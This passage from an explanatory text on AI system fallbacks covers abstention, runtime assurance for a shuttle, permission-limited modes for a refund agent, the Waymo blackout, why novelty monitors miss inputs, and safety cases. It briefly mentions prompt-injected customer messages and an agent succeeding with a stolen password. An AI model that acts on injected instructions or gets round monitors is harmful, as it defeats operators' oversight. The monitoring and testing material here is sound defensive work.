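The method guarantees each target error rate with 99.9 percent confidence, provided that later inputs come from the same distribution. To meet the 1 percent target, the network rejected about 21 percent of the images. If its error rate on the whole test set was about 6.5 percent, as in validation, it would have classified nearly three-quarters of the rejected images correctly. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the method guaranteed a 2 percent error rate while accepting almost 60 percent of the images, with an answer counted as correct if the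 right label was among the top five. These networks are old, but newer ones must also reject more inputs to reach a lower error rate.

A perfect ranking would reject only the errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this ideal as a benchmark. If a model has accuracy a when it answers everything, the best possible accuracy at coverage k is:

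- 1, if k is at most a
- a/k, if k is greater than a

With a perfect ranking, the CIFAR-10 network could cover 94.5 percent of inputs (0.9354/0.99) instead of 78.6 percent while keeping the error rate at 1 percent.

Rabanser and Papernot divide the shortfall among five causes: inherently ambiguous inputs, a model too weak for the task, a poor ranking of the inputs, small samples, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changes in the data. Separating the causes helps identify which repair might work. For example, more capacity can help when the model is too weak, but not when an image is too blurred for anyone to label.

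Recalibration, a common remedy, usually rescales the confidence scores without changing their ranking, so the model still rejects the same images at a given coverage. Recalibration does matter for Chow's rule, because the threshold of 1 − c is meaningful only if, for example, predictions made with 80 percent confidence are correct 80 percent of the time. To improve the ranking, Rabanser and Papernot favour methods that use more of the model's internal features or combine several models.

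Confidence can also mislead when the input belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on. A classifier trained only on pedestrians and cyclists must divide 100 percent confidence between the two even if the camera shows a horse, so it may report "cyclist" with 95 percent confidence. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that in extreme cases of this kind, Chow's rule accepts every input when it should reject them all, or the reverse. The paper therefore combines the classifier's confidence with a second score, which estimates how typical the input is of the training data compared with data from outside it.

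### Giving a coarser answer

Rejecting an input discards whatever the model did recognise. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) gives the example of a brain scan for which a model assigns a 33 percent probability to each of three types of malignant tumour. No single diagnosis passes a reasonable threshold, but together they give a 99 percent probability of malignancy, which is enough to alert a doctor.

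Their method arranges the classes in a tree, with specific classes at the ends of the branches and broader ones towards the root. It starts at the most likely specific class and climbs until the total probability of the classes below reaches the threshold. For one image classifier, a threshold of 0.77 reduced the error rate from 13 to 4 percent while coverage fell from 1 to 0.8. Coverage here measures how specific the answers are. For a tree with N specific classes, an answer that leaves n of them open has coverage:

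1 − log n / log N

Coverage measures how specific an answer is. It is 1 for an exact class and 0 for the root, which includes every class. A model could reach perfect accuracy by always predicting the root, so the error rate means little without the coverage.

Climbing also guarantees that raising the threshold never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, because every broader class above a correct class is also correct. Goren and colleagues compare it with a rule that picks the most specific class above the threshold anywhere in the tree. That rule lacks this guarantee and usually performs worse.

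Suppose the shuttle's detector gives 35 percent to "pedestrian", 30 percent each to "cyclist" and "wheelchair user", and 5 percent to "shadow". With a threshold of 80 percent, ordinary abstention returns nothing, but climbing to a broader class returns "person" with 95 percent. The formula gives that answer a coverage of only 0.21, although the braking program would respond the same way to a pedestrian, a cyclist or a wheelchair user. Designers should choose the broader classes according to what the rest of the system needs to know, and check coverage against that need.

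### Handing control to something simpler

When the detector abstains, something else has to control the shuttle. The Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, combines a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers have verified. A decision module chooses between them:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The module predicts the state the system would reach if it carried out the command until the next check.
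3. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the module allows the command.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. The module has to switch to the simple controller before the system leaves this region, because afterwards even a perfectly verified controller may be unable to prevent an accident. Runtime assurance is the broader term for arrangements like this, in which a trusted part supervises an untrusted one during operation.

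The shuttle's simple controller only brakes to a halt. It decelerates at 3 metres per second squared, a little more gently than in the earlier collision example, to help standing passengers keep their balance. Suppose it takes half a second to detect a problem and switch. By the earlier formula, with t as the delay and a as the deceleration, stopping from 8 metres a second takes:

vt + v²/2a = 8 × 0.5 + 8²/(2 × 3) = 4 + 10.7 = 14.7 metres

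The switch therefore has to begin while at least 14.7 metres of clear road remain. If the switch begins with 12 metres left, the shuttle is still moving at 4 metres a second when it reaches the end of the clear road.

If the camera fails, the radar shows only 10 metres of road. To find the highest speed v from which the shuttle can stop within distance d, the builders solve the same equation for v:

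v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad) = −1.5 + √62.25 ≈ 6.4 metres a second

They round this down to the limit of 6 in the table of modes, at which the shuttle stops within 9 metres. The result depends on all three quantities:

| Conditions | Highest speed, in metres a second |
|---|---|
| As above | 6.4 |
| Detecting and switching takes 1 second | 5.3 |
| A wet road allows only 2 metres per second squared | 5.4 |
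| Heavy rain cuts the radar's range to 5 metres | 4.2 |

A fixed limit of 6 would therefore be too high in the rain. The builders could lower it for all weather or let the shuttle calculate it from the conditions.

When the camera fails, the shuttle is still travelling at 8 metres a second, too fast to stop within the radar's 10-metre range. It therefore also has to rely on the last good camera image. If that image correctly showed 14.7 metres of clear road, the shuttle can stop within that distance. It may still be unable to stop in time if someone steps off the kerb just after the failure.

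The normal mode also has a weakness. If the detector misses a woman standing in the road, a decision module that relies on the detector will not switch in time. The module should measure the clear distance with the radar, but the radar cannot confirm the last 4.7 of the 14.7 metres, so at 8 metres a second the shuttle still depends partly on the detector that the module is supposed to supervise. The builders can accept this, buy a longer-range radar or limit the shuttle to 6 metres a second at all times.

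### Entering and leaving a mode

A change of mode depends on a runtime monitor, a component that signals when an assumption no longer holds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists five things that designers should specify for each condition they monitor. For the shuttle's camera, they might be:

| What to specify | For the shuttle's camera |
|---|---|
| The assumption | The camera shows at least 15 metres of road |
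| The signal and how often to check it | Sharpness and brightness of the image, 10 times a second |
| The rule for deciding that the assumption has failed | Three bad images in a row |
| The response and its deadline | Enter the camera-lost mode; brakes working within half a second of the failure |
| Who confirms or resolves the event | The operator in the control room |

The 0.5-second deadline limits how far the vehicle travels before it brakes. The monitor needs about 0.3 seconds to register three bad images, which leaves 0.2 seconds to switch and apply the brakes. If the builders waited for ten bad images to avoid false alarms, the delay would exceed a second and the speed limits would have to be lower.

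Some problems develop too slowly for a rule about three images to catch. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends watching for gradual signs, such as rising uncertainty or more frequent interventions, even if no single event counts as a failure. If the shuttle enters the camera-lost mode once a month in spring and twice a day by autumn, the lens may need replacing.

The conditions for leaving a degraded mode should be stricter than those for entering it. A camera with a loose cable may work for a few seconds at a time, and a shuttle that sped up after every good image would keep changing speed and jolting passengers. The framework requires someone to resolve the original problem and renew the permission to operate before normal service resumes. It also calls for a limit on automatic recovery attempts, since each one can add wear or delay.

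### When stopping is unsafe

Some systems cannot safely stop at once, although stopping is often the obvious fallback. The framework's examples are robots that are balancing, supporting a person or holding a hot object. If such a robot suddenly cuts power to its motors, it may fall or drop what it is carrying. It may instead need to put the object down, move slowly to a stable position or hold still under power until someone helps.

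The shuttle has the same problem on a railway crossing. Braking there protects the pedestrian ahead but leaves the passengers in the path of a train. The builders could require the shuttle to check for two working sensors and room on the far side before the crossing, and to enter only if it was likely to clear the tracks even after losing a sensor. More generally, under the framework, designers should reserve enough power for a safe recovery before a task begins, rather than just enough to finish the task if all goes well.

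A human driver is not always a safe fallback either. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a car that recognises its own uncertainty and alerts the driver, which helps only if the driver is awake. Under the framework, the person taking over should be told the machine's current state, task and remaining abilities, the hazard, the available actions and how much time is left. If understanding all this takes five seconds, a vehicle moving at 8 metres a second travels 40 metres in the meantime. People are more useful for decisions that can wait, such as whether a repaired shuttle may return to service.

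### Fallbacks for language models and agents

A language model can abstain by refusing, asking a question or passing the case to a person. For example, if a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a wrong refund costs $100 on average while an employee's review costs $5, then c is 0.05. By Chow's rule, the agent should escalate any case where its chance of being right is below 95 percent. This requires a confidence score that the shop has checked against real outcomes. It also requires enough employees, since reviewing 200 escalated cases a day at five minutes each takes almost 17 hours of work.

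A refusal in words is not enough for an agent with tools. As the framework notes, it has no effect if the agent can still carry out the forbidden action through code or another tool. The shop should therefore enforce each degraded mode by removing permissions in the software around the model:

| What has happened | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Read orders, write to customers and issue refunds up to $100 |
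| The order database returns old records | Read orders and draft refunds for an employee to approve |
| A customer's message contains instructions aimed at the agent | Read the order and pass the case to an employee |
| The agent has retried the same step five times | Nothing until an employee has looked at the case |

The framework describes four decisions about a requested action: allow it, restrict it, deny it or escalate it. In the second row of the table, the software restricts the agent to drafting refunds. Even in normal operation, the agent should have only the permissions its task needs, because a monitor may fail to detect the problem that should trigger a reduction in permissions.

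An error caught late does less damage if the action can be reversed. The shop can hold every refund for an hour before paying it, so that an employee can cancel a mistaken batch. An agent that edits files can work on a copy and let a person approve the changes. An email is harder to undo, so the agent should send it last, after checking everything else. Rollback also helps when stopping would do damage. If an agent halts halfway through moving customer records between two databases, some records may exist in both and others in neither. The agent should either finish the move or restore the original state, and the designers have to choose which before the move starts.

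If the main model is unavailable, a smaller model or a fixed rule can take over. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli et al., 2025) describes a fallback used in a clinical trial called Oralytics. A learning algorithm decided twice a day whether to send people a prompt about brushing their teeth. When the system could not retrieve the data it needed, it chose randomly among the available options with equal probability. This kept the trial running and its records complete, although the choices were no longer personalized. A random choice is acceptable there because an unnecessary prompt does little harm, but it would not be acceptable for deciding refunds.

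Ghosh and colleagues also warn against leaving the response to whoever notices the problem, because improvised decisions are often undocumented and hard to reproduce. Automatic fallbacks also need records. In a trial of HeartSteps, a system that encourages physical activity, the algorithm used estimated step counts when the real ones arrived late. The real counts later overwrote the estimates, so researchers could no longer reconstruct some of the algorithm's decisions. A system that changes modes should record which mode it was in and which data it used.

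To compare fallbacks, builders need to measure more than completed tasks. The framework distinguishes safe and unsafe successes from safe and unsafe failures. An agent that finishes its task with a stolen password has an unsafe success, and one that stops and hands over properly has a safe failure. The following illustrative results are for 1,000 tasks:

| Outcome | Agent A, without a fallback | Agent B, with a fallback |
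|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 920 | 900 |
| Unsafe success | 30 | 0 |
| Safe failure | 0 | 95 |
| Unsafe failure | 50 | 5 |

Agent A completes more tasks than agent B, and more of them safely, but it has 80 unsafe outcomes to agent B's 5. Whether agent B is preferable despite its 95 safe failures depends partly on how many of them were necessary, so the framework also separates justified interventions from needless ones. If 60 of the 95 tasks were harmless, the builders could try to improve how well the agent ranks cases by risk before loosening the threshold.

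## Why do fallbacks fail, and how are they tested?

Agent B can hand over a case properly only if an employee is free to take it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also relied on people as a fallback, and on 20 December 2025 too many of its cars in San Francisco sent requests for help at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. An unsure car could ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and then waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

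Waymo (2026) gave more figures in a filing to California's utilities commission, after first claiming that they were confidential. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, so the total does not show how often cars got stuck at dark lights. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of retrievals at 63. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this confuses stops with cars.

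The city gave its account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the police, fire and emergency departments. The filing lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

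| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car out of the way | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
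| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports than at any other time | SFMTA |

Waymo and the city disagree about how serious the event was. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved its cars, while the city documented at least four and believes there were more. The city concedes that it cannot easily separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the outage in its records. In its filing, Waymo argued that the event raised no safety issue for the commission to address. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologised and said they had not cancelled trips at once because their protocol was to get riders to their destinations, as The Voice of San Francisco reports.

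Critics focused on how Waymo managed the requests. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert, called it an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Before Waymo had given its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software handles each car independently. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants but declined to disclose their ratio to the fleet or how long cars blocked traffic, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from understaffing and how much from poor queue management.

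Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. A Waymo manager explains in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) that the company can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there no longer need to request confirmation before crossing. This removes much of the load on the assistants, but also a check that Waymo had added out of caution. The 7,000 successful crossings only partly justify removing the check, because people had confirmed an unknown number of them.

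California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also announces new state rules that require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials issue electronic orders to keep the cars out of an area. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

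A fix for blackouts does not help with other events that stop many cars. During holiday gridlock in July 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). On 18 November, several more caused jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo says it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*).

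### Safe for one car, unsafe for a fleet

Waiting a minute for help at a dark intersection is sensible for one car, but it causes trouble when hundreds of cars need the same few helpers. Suppose a town has 1,000 shuttles and 10 helpers, who each take one minute to answer a request. Together, the helpers can answer 600 requests an hour. A moving shuttle asks for help once every four hours on an ordinary day and twice an hour in a blackout.

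At first the shuttles send 2,000 requests an hour, so a queue forms. Shuttles send no new requests while they wait, so the queue stops growing once 700 are standing still. The 300 still moving then send 600 requests an hour (300 × 2), which matches the rate at which requests are handled.

| Situation | Shuttles standing still | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | About 4 | About 1 minute |
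| Blackout | 700 | 70 minutes |
| Blackout with 20 helpers | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Blackout with a quarter as many requests per shuttle | About 10 | Just over 1 minute |

Doubling the staff helps much less than cutting the number of requests, which supports Waymo's choice of fix. The calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that a shuttle can drive off as soon as it gets its answer, even if the shuttle in front is still waiting and blocks it.

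Even a trial with a hundred shuttles would have found nothing wrong with this fallback, because they would send at most 200 requests an hour, well within what 10 helpers can handle. Similarly, Waymo set up its confirmation checks during early deployment, and the company says they worked in smaller outages.

### Why monitors miss unfamiliar inputs

A fallback also fails if nothing triggers it. The shuttle's camera monitor checks sharpness and brightness, so it detects mud on the lens but not a clear image of something absent from the detector's training data. Builders therefore often add a novelty monitor, which estimates how much an input differs from that data.

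Many novelty monitors work from the detector's own features, the lists of numbers that its inner layers calculate from an image. The monitor stores where the training images lie in this space and raises an alarm if a new image lies far from all of them. But the detector learned its features for another task, telling pedestrians from their surroundings, and training may have discarded exactly what makes the new image unusual. Let φ(x) be the features of image x. If an unfamiliar image x and a familiar image x′ satisfy

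φ(x) = φ(x′)

then every monitor that uses only φ must give them the same score.

Umbrellas could cause this problem for the shuttle. If the training images show many café parasols, correctly labelled as background, a woman behind an open umbrella may produce nearly the same features as a parasol. The detector then reports a clear road with high confidence, and the monitor raises no alarm because the features are familiar. Raising the monitor's sensitivity would not help, since the two images get almost the same score at any setting.

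Any check that shares data with the thing it checks can be affected by the same fault. Huang and colleagues found this when both runs of a repeated calculation used the same damaged record of the prompt. Using features from a separately trained model, or a second sensor, makes a shared fault less likely.

Builders can easily overestimate how well a novelty monitor works. If they use pictures of snow to choose its alarm threshold and then test it on other pictures of snow, they learn only how well it recognises snow. A better test withholds entire kinds of novelty, such as fog or carnival costumes, from the people who tune the monitor. Even then, the result is an average over the kinds of novelty the testers thought to include.

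### What false alarms cost

An unfamiliar input is often harmless. The detector may recognise a person in a purple raincoat even if it has never seen one, and an alarm would then only slow the shuttle down. Uncertainty also predicts error only roughly, and Geifman and El-Yaniv's network probably rejected many photographs that it would have classified correctly.

Suppose a novelty monitor wrongly raises an alarm in 5 percent of a shuttle's encounters with pedestrians. At 10 encounters an hour, that is one false alarm every two hours, which passengers might tolerate. But if every alarm goes to a helper, 1,000 shuttles would send the helpers 500 false alarms an hour. The 10 helpers can answer only 600 requests an hour, so false alarms would take up most of their capacity. Helpers who dismiss hundreds of false alarms a day may also start to dismiss real ones.

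Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms much less when the monitor's mistakes are not independent. The shuttle's camera monitor checks 10 images a second and switches modes after three bad ones in a row. If it wrongly judges 1 percent of images to be bad, independently each time, it will switch needlessly about once in 28 hours. But a raindrop stays on the lens from one image to the next. If each wrong judgement is followed by another half of the time, the same 1 percent error rate causes about 45 needless switches an hour.

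It can also be hard to tell afterwards which alarms were false. Most of Waymo's stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, but that does not mean they could have done so without an answer. Waymo notes that unless an expert reviews each stop, it is not always certain whether the car needed help.

### When the backup fails too

Suppose the shuttle gets a backup, a second detector that can apply the brakes by itself and misses 2 percent of pedestrians. The earlier calculation gave an upper limit of 5 hazardous events in 10,000 hours for the shuttle without it. If the two detectors fail independently, the new rate is:

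0.0005 × 0.02 = 0.00001

That is 1 in 100,000 hours, a 50-fold improvement and just enough for a town that accepts one hazardous event in 100,000 hours.

Now suppose that 10 percent of the main detector's dangerous misses have a cause that also defeats the backup, such as low sun shining into both cameras. In those cases the backup always fails. In the other 90 percent, it still fails 2 percent of the time:

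0.0005 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.0005 × 0.118 = 0.000059

The rate is now 5.9 in 100,000 hours, almost six times what the town accepts, and the benefit has fallen from 50-fold to about 8-fold. The result is very sensitive to the share of common causes:

| Share of main misses with a common cause | Hazardous events per 100,000 hours | Improvement over no backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 50-fold |
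| 1 percent | 1.5 | 34-fold |
| 10 percent | 5.9 | 8-fold |
| 50 percent | 25.5 | 2-fold |

Making the backup more accurate would hardly reduce the rate of hazardous events. With a 10 percent share of common causes, a backup that never failed for any other reason would still leave 5 hazardous events per 100,000 hours. Halving the share to 5 percent lowers the rate to about 3.5. The builders should therefore spend their money on making the backup differ more from the main system, for example by using radar, before they try to make it more accurate.

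The common cause can also be outside the vehicle. In San Francisco, the outage that darkened the traffic lights also cut power at some of Waymo's facilities, according to its filing. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that cellular networks went down as well. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests rather than to lost connections, but a fallback that needs both a remote worker and a phone network can fail in a disaster if either is unavailable.

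### Do separately trained models fail on the same inputs?

Training two models separately does not make their failures independent, because some inputs are hard for almost any model. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly trained model fails on input x. The probability that two such models both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals:

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

Two models' failures would be independent only if the variance in difficulty were zero, meaning every input was equally hard. Suppose instead that 98 percent of pedestrians are easy and never missed, and that each model independently misses half of the other 2 percent. Each model then misses 1 percent of pedestrians overall, but both miss the same pedestrian in 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent, of cases. That is 50 times the 0.01 percent expected if their failures were independent across all pedestrians.

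Published studies find that many pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults, which suggests that such shared difficulties are common. These studies compare groups of people, so they do not show whether different detectors miss the same child in the same picture. Language models can share errors too. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, three models underrated the worst cases, so a majority vote among them would have underrated those cases as well.

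Builders can measure the overlap by testing the backup on inputs that the main model got wrong. The shuttle team already has 100 pedestrians whom its detector missed in the image test. A backup camera model that misses 2 percent of people should miss about 2 of these if the errors are independent, and about 12 if a tenth of the detector's misses have a common cause. Testing the backup only on ordinary images would show a 2 percent miss rate in both cases.

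### Testing the whole system

Injecting faults into a single component shows how often they spread, but to test a fallback, the team has to force a fault while the rest of the system is running. On a closed track, it can disconnect the camera as the shuttle approaches a dummy at 8 metres a second, then cut the power supply that the camera shares with other equipment. If the monitor runs on the same computer as the detector, a crash may stop both. A safer design brakes whenever a regular "all is well" signal stops arriving.

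Timing tests should measure the slowest switches to the fallback, because a few slow ones barely change the average. The shuttle needs 14.7 metres to stop from full speed if detecting the fault and switching take half a second. If 1 switch in 100 takes a full second, the average rises by only 0.005 seconds, but that one stop needs 18.7 metres. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 switch in 100 misses the deadline, the team needs about 300 switches in a row that meet it. The team should run these tests with the processor as busy as it would be in a crowded street.

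The people who take over need tests as well. SFMTA asks regulators to require emergency plans that suit the size of each company's fleet, and exercises with the city's agencies, both tabletop and on the road where an agency requests it. It also wants companies to update their plans as their fleets grow. An unannounced drill could send the shuttle company's helpers 2,000 simulated requests in an hour while someone calls the emergency hotline. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that companies also need backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Switching off the main control room during the drill would test the backup.

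The shop with the refund agent can run the same drill with invented orders. If 2,000 customers a day ask for refunds and the agent normally escalates 200, employees need about 17 hours to review them. When the order database returns old records, the agent is only allowed to draft refunds, so employees must approve all 2,000, which takes about 167 hours. The drill lets the shop discover this extra work before real customers are waiting.

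Some faults appear only when a system changes modes repeatedly. The shuttle's four modes allow eight changes, counting the returns to normal, so the team can test each one. The team should also switch the camera signal on and off every few seconds, as a loose cable would. The shuttle should enter the camera-lost mode once and stay there until an operator responds. Another test makes the radar fail during the half-second while the shuttle is still reacting to the loss of the camera.

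A fallback that works for a minute may not last an hour, as the cars with empty batteries showed in July. To test for this, the team should leave a halted shuttle standing, with its lights and radio on, for as long as a retrieval crew might take to arrive on a bad day.

Recovery can be as dangerous as the fault. Before the shuttle restarts after a halt, the team should place a dummy in the camera's blind spot at the front bumper and check that the brakes stay on. A fleet's recovery needs testing too. If a company marks a district as blacked out so that its cars stop sending queries about dark signals, somebody has to remove the mark when the power returns, and the test should continue until every car is back to its normal rules.

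## When is the evidence enough to deploy a model?

After the drills, the shuttle's builders have hazard lists, test results, an injury estimate and a set of fallbacks. Somebody then has to decide whether the shuttle may carry passengers. A safety case is a structured argument, based on such material, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of claims that could turn out to be false, evidence such as test reports, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

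The arguments need the closest reading, because each kind of evidence covers different cases. A team with both a proof and a road test still has to argue that one or the other covers the pedestrians its vehicle will encounter.

### A short safety case for the shuttle

The town accepts one hazardous event in 100,000 hours, meaning one occasion when the shuttle is too close to a pedestrian to stop. The builders limit their claim to daylight and dry weather, because only 60 of their 3,000 test encounters took place after dark and they know that the detector misses people with umbrellas. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

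**Claim:** On its usual route, in daylight and dry weather, the shuttle causes at most one hazardous event in 100,000 hours.

The argument for deploying the shuttle is that, with both sensors working, a hazardous event can happen only if the detector misses a pedestrian for too long and the backup detector also misses her. If a sensor fails, the shuttle slows down or stops.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weakness |
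|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 | No misses in 2,940 daytime encounters | A 95 percent limit, for this version in this town |
| At most 5 percent of misses last too long | None | **Named gap:** the figure is a guess |
| The backup misses 12 percent of the people the detector misses | It missed 12 of 100 such people in photographs | Photographs are not whole approaches |
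| The shuttle switches to its fallback in time | 300 forced switches met the deadline | Up to 1 switch in 100 could still be late |

At 10 encounters an hour, the first three lines give:

10 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.00006

That is 6 hazardous events in 100,000 hours, so the evidence does not support the claim even if the guess is right. If every miss lasts too long, there are 120 hazardous events in the same period.

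Writing out the case shows the builders what to do next. They can replace the guess by timing the detector's misses on recorded video. If the 5 and 12 percent figures are correct, the detector must miss no more than 1 pedestrian in 6,000, and demonstrating that takes about 18,000 encounters without a miss. Until then, they could run the shuttle with an attendant who can brake, but that is a different safety claim and needs evidence that attendants stay alert.

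A case can also be weaker than any of the claims that support it. If the builders are 95 percent sure of each of four claims, they may be only 80 percent sure that all four are true.

### Do safety cases mislead the people who write them?

Leveson has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and stop when they have enough. She would rather have analysts try to show that it is unsafe.

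The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years.

Defenders reply that the bias comes from wanting to launch, which a team with test reports but no written argument wants just as much. A written argument at least gives an outsider something to challenge. They recommend appointing someone to argue against the case and recording the known doubts in it. For the shuttle, this critic might point out a gap in the four supporting claims: people also carry parasols on sunny days, so restricting the service to dry weather does not remove the umbrella problem.

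The reply is convincing if the critic can delay the launch, but the Nimrod problem remains if the critic reports to the manager whose bonus depends on the launch date.

### What standards and laws ask for

Several voluntary standards call for a reasoned argument of this kind. UL 4600, first issued in 2020 for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, and argue from evidence that the component meets those requirements. Neither standard sets a single failure rate that would make every vehicle acceptable.

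A more general document, TS 42119-3, is still a draft. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of that draft, describes how to use formal methods, simulation and evaluation alongside ordinary testing, but offers no single approach for all AI systems. National bodies voted on it until September 2025, and it went back to the committee the next month. A second final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), followed. The 2025 text also notes that driverless cars have so far driven mostly among human drivers, which is easy to overlook in road tests. As more driverless cars take to the road, the conditions under which they passed their tests will disappear.

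Aircraft certification rules are binding, but much of the aviation material on machine learning is guidance. In a 2024 concept paper on systems that assist or work with people, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data and the training process as well as the finished model.

The EU's AI Act legally requires risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and suitable levels of accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a threshold to fit the results. But providers choose the thresholds themselves, and for most stand-alone systems they also assess their own compliance.

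These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, they would mostly not apply to the shuttle, because the Act leaves road vehicles largely to separate vehicle legislation. Duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including adversarial testing, have applied since August 2025.

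### Three bugs that evaluations did not show

Meeting a threshold before release helps only if users receive the model that met it. In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models did not, and they got poor answers as a result. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the serving software.

| Bug | Started | Reach | Correction |
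|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16 percent in the worst hour | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| The software gave unlikely tokens a high probability, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rolled back on 2 September |
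| A compiler bug sometimes made the software drop the most probable token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for the chip, had contained the bug for some time. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem, and the workaround happened to hide this bug too. In August they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed the compiler bug, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running.

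Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a release to a small "canary" group. The evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. They were also too noisy, and a rough calculation shows how easily they could miss a fault this small. If a misrouted request is 20 percentage points more likely to get a wrong answer, and 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions with a score near 80 percent, chance alone can move the result by about 2.5 points either way.

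The average also understates how many people were affected. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in that period had at least one misrouted message. Routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too.

Diagnosis also took longer because each bug had different symptoms on different hardware, and because privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, but nobody connected the two at first.

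Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and committed to running evaluations continuously on the live system. It also added a test for unexpected characters and replaced its approximate method for finding the most probable tokens with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter who was struck by an apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, and by a plan that relied on more evaluations. His criticism is fair for the third bug, because the specification is clear. The fast method must return the same top token as the exact one, and engineers can check this for thousands of batch sizes without judging any answers. A unit test would have helped less with the misrouted requests,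 since each server may have worked correctly and the mistake was sending requests to the wrong one.

### A launch that testing stopped

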